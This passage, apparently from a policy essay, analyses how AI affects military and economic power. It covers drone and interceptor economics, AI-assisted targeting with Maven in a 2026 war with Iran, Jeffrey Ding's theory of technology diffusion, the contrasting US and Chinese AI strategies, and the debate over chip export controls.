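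Drones that explode don't fit the square law well, because they can't survive to fight again. They are closer to ammunition, so the number of hits equals the number launched times each one's chance of success. A thousand drones that succeed 30% of the time do as much damage as three thousand that succeed 10%. RAND's argument for numbers is therefore stronger for aircraft that return from battle than for the weapons that dominate in Ukraine, whose main advantage is their price.

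### Cheap drones against expensive interceptors

Defenders can shoot drones down, but doing so often costs much more than the attack. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners stopped almost all of them, but the defense reportedly cost about $1 billion, compared with $80 million for the attack.

That ratio overstates how badly the defenders did. A $1 million interceptor is worth firing at a $30,000 drone if it saves a $500 million power station. And a defender with more than 12.5 times the attacker's military budget could, in principle, outlast the attacker. The greater danger is that the defender will run out of interceptors, which take much longer to make than drones.

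Drones and missiles of this kind arrive in groups, or salvos, and the naval researcher Wayne Hughes showed that salvos follow different rules from gunfire. Suppose a base can shoot down 80 drones in one raid. If the enemy sends 80, none get through, but if it sends 100, or 25% more, 20 do. As Davis explains, a weaker fleet can even destroy a stronger one if it fires first and overwhelms the other's defenses.

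Many cheap weapons can therefore help a few expensive ones get through. Suppose the base has 100 interceptors, and the attacker has ten powerful missiles and 190 drones. If the missiles come alone, the base stops all ten. If they come with the drones and the defenders can't tell them apart, the base stops half of the 200 weapons, and about five missiles get through. Horowitz and Schwartz recommend buying both kinds of weapon for this reason.

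Better AI could reverse the outcome. If the defenders had software that distinguished missiles from drones, they could shoot down all ten missiles first and then use the other 90 interceptors on drones. The attacker could respond with better decoys. Burdette and colleagues imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy's sensors. They expect hiding to remain possible, partly because combining data from many sensors is a mathematical problem that no known method can always solve quickly. But that difficulty concerns the hardest cases, and most real battlefields may be easier. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyze information it doesn't have.

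### Software improves every drone at once

A country that wants better engines has to pay for them on every aircraft, so it can afford fewer aircraft. But software costs almost nothing to copy once developed, so a country can use it to improve a million drones without having to buy many fewer.

Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits its target 10% of the time. New software raises that to 30%, but it costs $50 million to develop and each drone needs a $200 chip to run it. A military could instead get the same number of hits by buying three times as many drones.

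| Drones | Hits without the software | Hits with it | Cost of software and chips | Cost of buying more drones instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $52 million | $10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | $250 million | $1 billion |

The small force should buy more drones, and the large force should buy the software. A lead in AI is therefore worth most to a country that already has many drones. If that country launches 100,000 drones a month and keeps the software to itself for three months, it gains 60,000 extra hits. A country that launches 1,000 a month gains 600 from the same lead.

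Flying more drones also helps a country build better software, because every flight records video that developers can use to train the next model. Davis quotes a Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Dmitriev, who calls the footage "food for the AI".

The software that matters here may have little to do with frontier models. A drone has little power to spare. Davis estimates that one carrying an Nvidia H100 chip and a spare battery could run the chip for only about ten seconds. So drones must either run small models for narrow tasks or send their data to a computer on the ground. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small model that makes exploding drones more accurate can matter more in war than a far more powerful general model used for peaceful purposes. A country with the best frontier model might still gain an indirect advantage by using it to design and test small models faster.

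Russia built a useful weapon, the Lancet drone, without a frontier model, access to the best chips or a legal supply of chips. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that Russia built the drone under sanctions and used smuggled Nvidia modules to find targets. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% by mid-2024, often against equipment worth several million dollars. That figure may leave out many failures, so it isn't comparable with the one-in-ten rate reported for exploding drones in general.

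Every copy of the software also has the same weaknesses. If the enemy learns that a certain pattern of paint confuses it, they can cheaply protect all their vehicles by painting them that way. They may also recover a drone that failed to explode and extract the model from it. A lead in drone software may therefore last only until the enemy has examined a few wrecks, after which the country with more factories has the advantage again.

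Militaries still have to choose between better weapons and more weapons when quality depends on hardware. Submarines have to be quiet and bombers have to avoid radar, and a software update can't give a $500 drone either ability. The debate over quality and numbers is much older than AI, and Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) describe American plans to rely on cheaper, more numerous weapons as a wager. In contrast, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think that large numbers of drones that are just good enough for their part of a mission could help the United States against an opponent with larger forces. That would be harder against China, which could probably build far more drones.

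### Maven and the speed of targeting

AI can also help commanders decide what to attack, which lets the same force strike more targets in a day without better weapons or more of them.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military had struck more than 13,000 targets by mid-April. AI tools combined intelligence, and they helped rank the targets and plan which forces would attack them.

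A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. If 50 officers split the work around the clock, each would have 72 minutes per target. Five officers would have about seven minutes. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets months earlier, which would have left more time for checking, but also more time for the information to go out of date.

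One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

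The role of the underlying AI model is also unclear. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer can supply a leading model to an army without knowing how the army uses it.

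If outdated intelligence was the cause, a more capable model might not have prevented the strike. It could have noticed that two records of the same building disagreed, but only if someone had given it both, and the warning would have helped only if people heeded it. Faster targeting increases the harm from such failures. If 1% of targets are mistakes, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten. To make only one mistake a day, the faster force would have to cut its error rate to 0.1%.

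The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran but did not lead to strategic success. Destroying targets faster gives a government more power only if the losses make its opponent give in, and that depends on which targets the government chooses and what it demands.

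## National strategies built on leading or on spreading

A government can spend money on building a better AI model or on helping hospitals, factories and farms use existing models. Suppose one country's AI raises output by 50% wherever people use it, but they use it in only a tenth of the economy. Another country's AI raises output by only 30%, but people use it in four-tenths of the economy. Total output rises by 5% in the first country and 12% in the second. To catch up through better models alone, the first country would need AI that more than doubles output wherever people use it.

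The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks countries have historically gained more power from adopting new technology widely than from leading in its development. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, compares two theories of how new technology shifts power between states.

### Ding's two theories

In the usual account, a country rises by being first in a new, fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles or chemicals. It keeps the best inventions at home and earns large profits because nobody else can make the same products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who summarizes this view by saying that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

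Ding's own theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and which almost every industry can use. He argues that the country that adopts such a technology most widely pulls ahead, even if another country invented it.

| | Leading sectors | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| When the economy benefits | Almost at once | After decades |
| What gives a country the advantage | Inventing first | Adopting most widely |
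| Where productivity grows | A few industries | Most of the economy |
| Whom the country needs to train | The best scientists | Many competent engineers |

Adoption is slow because each industry has to reorganize. In the ECIPE interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, Ding describes how American factories switched to electricity. A single steam engine used to drive all the machines in a factory through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced it with electric motors that each drove a group of machines. They made full use of electricity only when they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. Electricity took about four decades to raise productivity across the economy.

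When adoption is that slow, a short lead in invention matters very little. Suppose the leader spreads a technology through its economy at a steady pace over 40 years. A follower starts three months later but needs only 20 years. The follower overtakes the leader six months after the leader started, when the technology has reached just over 1% of each economy.

### Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan

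During the first Industrial Revolution, Britain became more productive than France and the Netherlands. Ding attributes this to the spread of iron machinery through many industries, rather than to Britain's dominance in cotton. Britain had more people with a basic knowledge of mechanics, which many learned at evening lectures. Others credit Britain's cheap coal, but Ding replies that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery began to spread quickly.

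Between 1870 and 1913, Germany led the world in chemicals, and Americans went there to earn chemistry doctorates. Yet the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in productivity. American universities such as MIT turned chemical processes into the general discipline of chemical engineering, which oil refiners and food companies could also use. Ding also credits the spread of machine tools through American industry.

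In the 1980s, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics, but Japan did not overtake the United States. Ding argues that this was because computers spread more widely through the American economy, which led to a productivity boom in the 1990s. He uses Germany and Japan to show that a country can dominate an important industry without becoming the leading economy.

Ding (2023) limits his claim to economic growth. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he told a US Senate committee that his argument has "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. He accepted that being first may matter more for military power, prestige and control of supply chains, but noted that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to supply it to most of its units. In the interview, he added that countries have historically become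 economic leaders first and turned that into military strength later. His argument is therefore of little help to a government that expects a war next year.

### The critics and the question of AI that spreads itself

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Drezner argues that the theory in Ding's book works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. He adds that politicians have little reason to invest in something whose benefits arrive decades later, and that Ding says almost nothing about the political fights over adoption. Ding replies that researchers can spot general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patents mention them, but he agrees that the politics needs more study.

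David Kang objects that Japan's population was too small for it to overtake the United States, however widely it used computers. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match America's total output. Ding answers that he is explaining productivity as well as size, and that Japan's total output reached 71% of America's, while China's is now about 65%. Kang's objection makes Japan weak evidence about which economy will become the largest, but it does not explain why American productivity grew faster.

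Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. Ding does not address this objection in his reply, although it may be the most important one. His theory depends on engineers who adapt a technology to each industry. If AI agents can do that work, a country with few engineers but plenty of chips might adopt AI quickly.

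Faster adoption would also make a short lead more valuable. In the earlier example, suppose AI lets the leader finish adopting it in one year instead of 40, and the follower in six months instead of 20 years. The follower still overtakes the leader after six months, but by then AI has reached half of the leader's economy instead of 1%.

AI can remove only some of the obstacles, though. An agent can write the software that connects a hospital's records, but the hospital still has to retrain its staff and overcome opposition from people who benefit from the old system. Ding himself doesn't expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030.

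### What the American and Chinese plans contain

*Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), by the part of JPMorganChase that advises clients on geopolitics, describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that low prices, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. The bank argues that a much cheaper model that is 90% as capable as the best will win most ordinary customers.

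Each government's plans also include some of the other's strategy:

| | Aims to lead | Aims to spread |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Faster frontier innovation, new data centers and power plants, secure supply chains | Wider use at home, exports of American chips and models |
| **China** | Major breakthroughs by 2025, the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, self-reliance in chips | "AI+", a program to bring AI into the economy, science and government |

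The American aims come mostly from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, interprets that plan as a strategy for winning market share, which is hard to do while keeping the best technology secret. China's goals for 2025 and 2030 date from 2017, and "AI+" is part of its latest Five-Year Plan.

Asia Society contrasts America's pursuit of superintelligence with Chinese companies' large-scale deployment of "good enough" AI. It compares the two countries to hunters who can catch hares alone but need each other to catch a stag. On this view, the United States is hunting the stag alone and may get nothing. The comparison is doubtful, because an American company doesn't need China's help to build a more capable model. It fits AI safety better, since one country's precautions may achieve little if the other takes none.

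China's open-weight models are less a product of government strategy than they appear. Asia Society explains that Alibaba published its models to attract cloud customers, and DeepSeek published its own to attract researchers. JPMorganChase notes that some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed because open ones earn less.

Wanting to spread AI doesn't make a country good at it. JPMorganChase cites Ding on the importance of adoption, but Ding's evidence suggested that China was bad at it. Using rankings from 2020, he found that China placed about 14th in the world on average for measures of innovation and 47th for measures of its ability to spread technology, while the United States placed 12th and 27th. He also counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and only 29 in China.

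These figures are old, and China may have improved since. In 2023, Ding also described Chinese language models as years behind, a gap that has since shrunk to months. But China's emphasis on adoption could partly reflect how much adoption it still has to achieve. According to JPMorganChase, some estimates are that as many as 80% of China's data centers may be idle.

### What smaller powers can aim for

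The European Union also wants both to lead in AI and to spread it. Segal writes that the EU and other middle powers hope spreading AI will matter at least as much as inventing it, but also want an advantage in some part of the supply chain. Segal counts three notable AI models in Europe in 2024 and 40 in the United States. JPMorganChase reports that the EU has less than a quarter of America's data center capacity.

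Segal warns that middle powers may never catch up if frontier models keep needing enormous resources and begin to improve themselves. Ding is more hopeful about Europe, though he admits he hasn't looked at all the data. In the ECIPE interview, he said Europe can compete in productivity without technology giants if it adopts AI faster and more thoroughly than others. He added that careful regulation might even help in the long run by making people trust AI more.

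*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) concludes that the United States and China are in a separate contest to be first in AI, while every other country needs only AI that is good enough for its purposes. Späth thinks other countries are mistaken to pursue the frontier. Since none of them can control the whole supply chain, he argues, they should choose whom to depend on and negotiate the terms. Späth wrote the analysis as part of a cooperation with Austria's defense ministry, and its advice suits a country of Austria's size.

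India has tried to avoid depending on either the United States or China alone. Leicht notes that it often seeks tolerable relations with China while tying its economy closely to the United States and its technology companies. That can work as long as both powers want to sell AI. If they start treating their best models as military secrets, a country like India might have to choose a patron and prove it can protect the patron's technology. It would then gain access to better models but lose some of its freedom to disagree with the patron.

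### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have imposed their own controls. China cannot buy the most advanced circuit-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Its manufacturers use older machines that require more steps, so they produce fewer chips, and those chips cost more and are less reliable.

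The controls can slow adoption as well as invention. JPMorganChase points out that serving a model to millions of users can take more computing than training it. A country with too few chips may therefore have an excellent model that it cannot offer to all its hospitals and factories.

People disagree about how well the controls work. Asia Society says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the United States was tightening its controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese companies stay close by exploiting loopholes, and that without the controls they might have matched or overtaken American ones. The size of the gap can't settle the disagreement because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls.

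American export controls on chips have loopholes. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Still, executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of chips as a major constraint, which is good evidence that the controls have some effect.

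Export controls may also encourage China to build its own chips, as Asia Society argues. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programs began before the controls, and that Huawei's output will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China's government has put self-reliance ahead of quick adoption. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it, and in the spring of 2026 none appeared to have been sold.

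China can restrict exports too, and leading in AI did not protect the United States from that pressure. In 2025, China limited sales of critical minerals that chipmakers need, and Washington hesitated to retaliate because it depended on Chinese supplies.

Both authors have a stake in the debate. Anthropic sells frontier models, and the restrictions it wants would hold back its Chinese competitors. Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society essay, spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, work that depends on trade between the two countries.

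### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic argues for protecting the lead by imagining two futures. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes and stops Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match that year's models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their software, set international rules and negotiate with China from a position of strength.

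In the second future, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, adequate systems around the world. Anthropic fears that China would use AI to automate repression, which has so far required the cooperation of many people. It also fears that close competition would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing.

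The second future resembles 2026, when most general estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the frontier. The United States does badly in it mainly because China adopts AI faster. Anthropic calls model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but concedes that faster adoption could outweigh having less intelligent models. Its scenarios therefore support spending on adoption as well as protecting the lead.

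Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability within weeks, which would make even a short lead valuable. But certification can take long enough to eliminate that lead. Asia Society cites reports that the United States planned its 2026 operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old.

Older AI can still be very useful to an armed force that reorganizes around it. Späth reports that in tests, 20 people using the Maven targeting system matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those results date from 2024 or earlier, so the gain did not depend on 2026 models.

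### What adoption figures show about power

Ding compared how widely American and Chinese businesses could use AI by looking at their adoption of cloud computing, which many uses of AI require. In 2018, the adoption rate averaged over 85% among American companies, more than twice the rate among Chinese ones. That was years before ChatGPT, so these figures are a poor guide to which country adopts AI faster now.

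More recent figures for Chinese AI count users and downloads instead. In the spring of 2026, Asia Society reported that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had over 100 million daily users and that people worldwide had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Neither number measures how many Chinese businesses use AI, and a downloaded model may serve a million customers or never be used.

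Rankings of the most popular models depend on which users they cover. Chinese models were four of the six most used in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to Asia Society. But Anthropic notes that businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones.

Even surveys that ask the same question in both countries can mislead. In the ECIPE interview, Ding warned that a company may count as an adopter because one employee tries ChatGPT, and that some Chinese hospitals announced they had integrated DeepSeek mainly for publicity. Such a survey would count them the same as a factory that rearranges its production around AI.

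Adoption figures also don't measure a country's power over others. If AI makes the factories of two rival countries 10% more productive, both become richer but neither can coerce the other more easily. Adoption abroad can give the supplier's country more direct power, but mainly over customers who rent their AI. China may be able to cut off a foreign ministry that rents Qwen from an Alibaba data center, but not one that runs Qwen on its own computers. Download counts therefore probably overstate China's leverage, although JPMorganChase expects widely used Chinese models to also influence other countries' technical standards and data rules.

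### Military value, economic value and copying

Whether a government should guard its best models or spread them depends on what the models are good for and how soon others can copy them. Leicht argues that a country can restrict access to its AI without losing much if the value is mainly military. If the value is mainly economic, the country benefits from a lead only when people throughout the economy can use the AI, and strict secrecy makes that hard.

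| | Rivals can copy the model within months | Rivals need years to copy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly economic value** | Spread it quickly | Sell access widely, but keep the weights |
| **Mainly military value** | Put it into service before rivals catch up | Restrict access and protect the lead |

Suppose a model would add $20 billion a month to a country's economy, and rivals could copy it three months after its release. Holding it back for a year would cost the country $240 billion and delay the rivals' copies by a year. That isn't worth it if the model mainly improves accounting, but it may be if the model can locate enemy submarines. If rivals are about to develop the same ability on their own, the country would lose most of that money for a much shorter delay.

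As long as advanced chips are scarce, the United States can also limit how widely a rival uses the models it copies. Leicht expects this leverage to weaken if Chinese chips become competitive or if good models can run on ordinary hardware.

Many frontier models have both military and civilian uses, so a government can't always guard the military abilities and spread the rest. Anthropic tried to do this in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders and kept selling its weaker models to everyone. Companies without access had to wait for the new model's help with ordinary programming as well as security.
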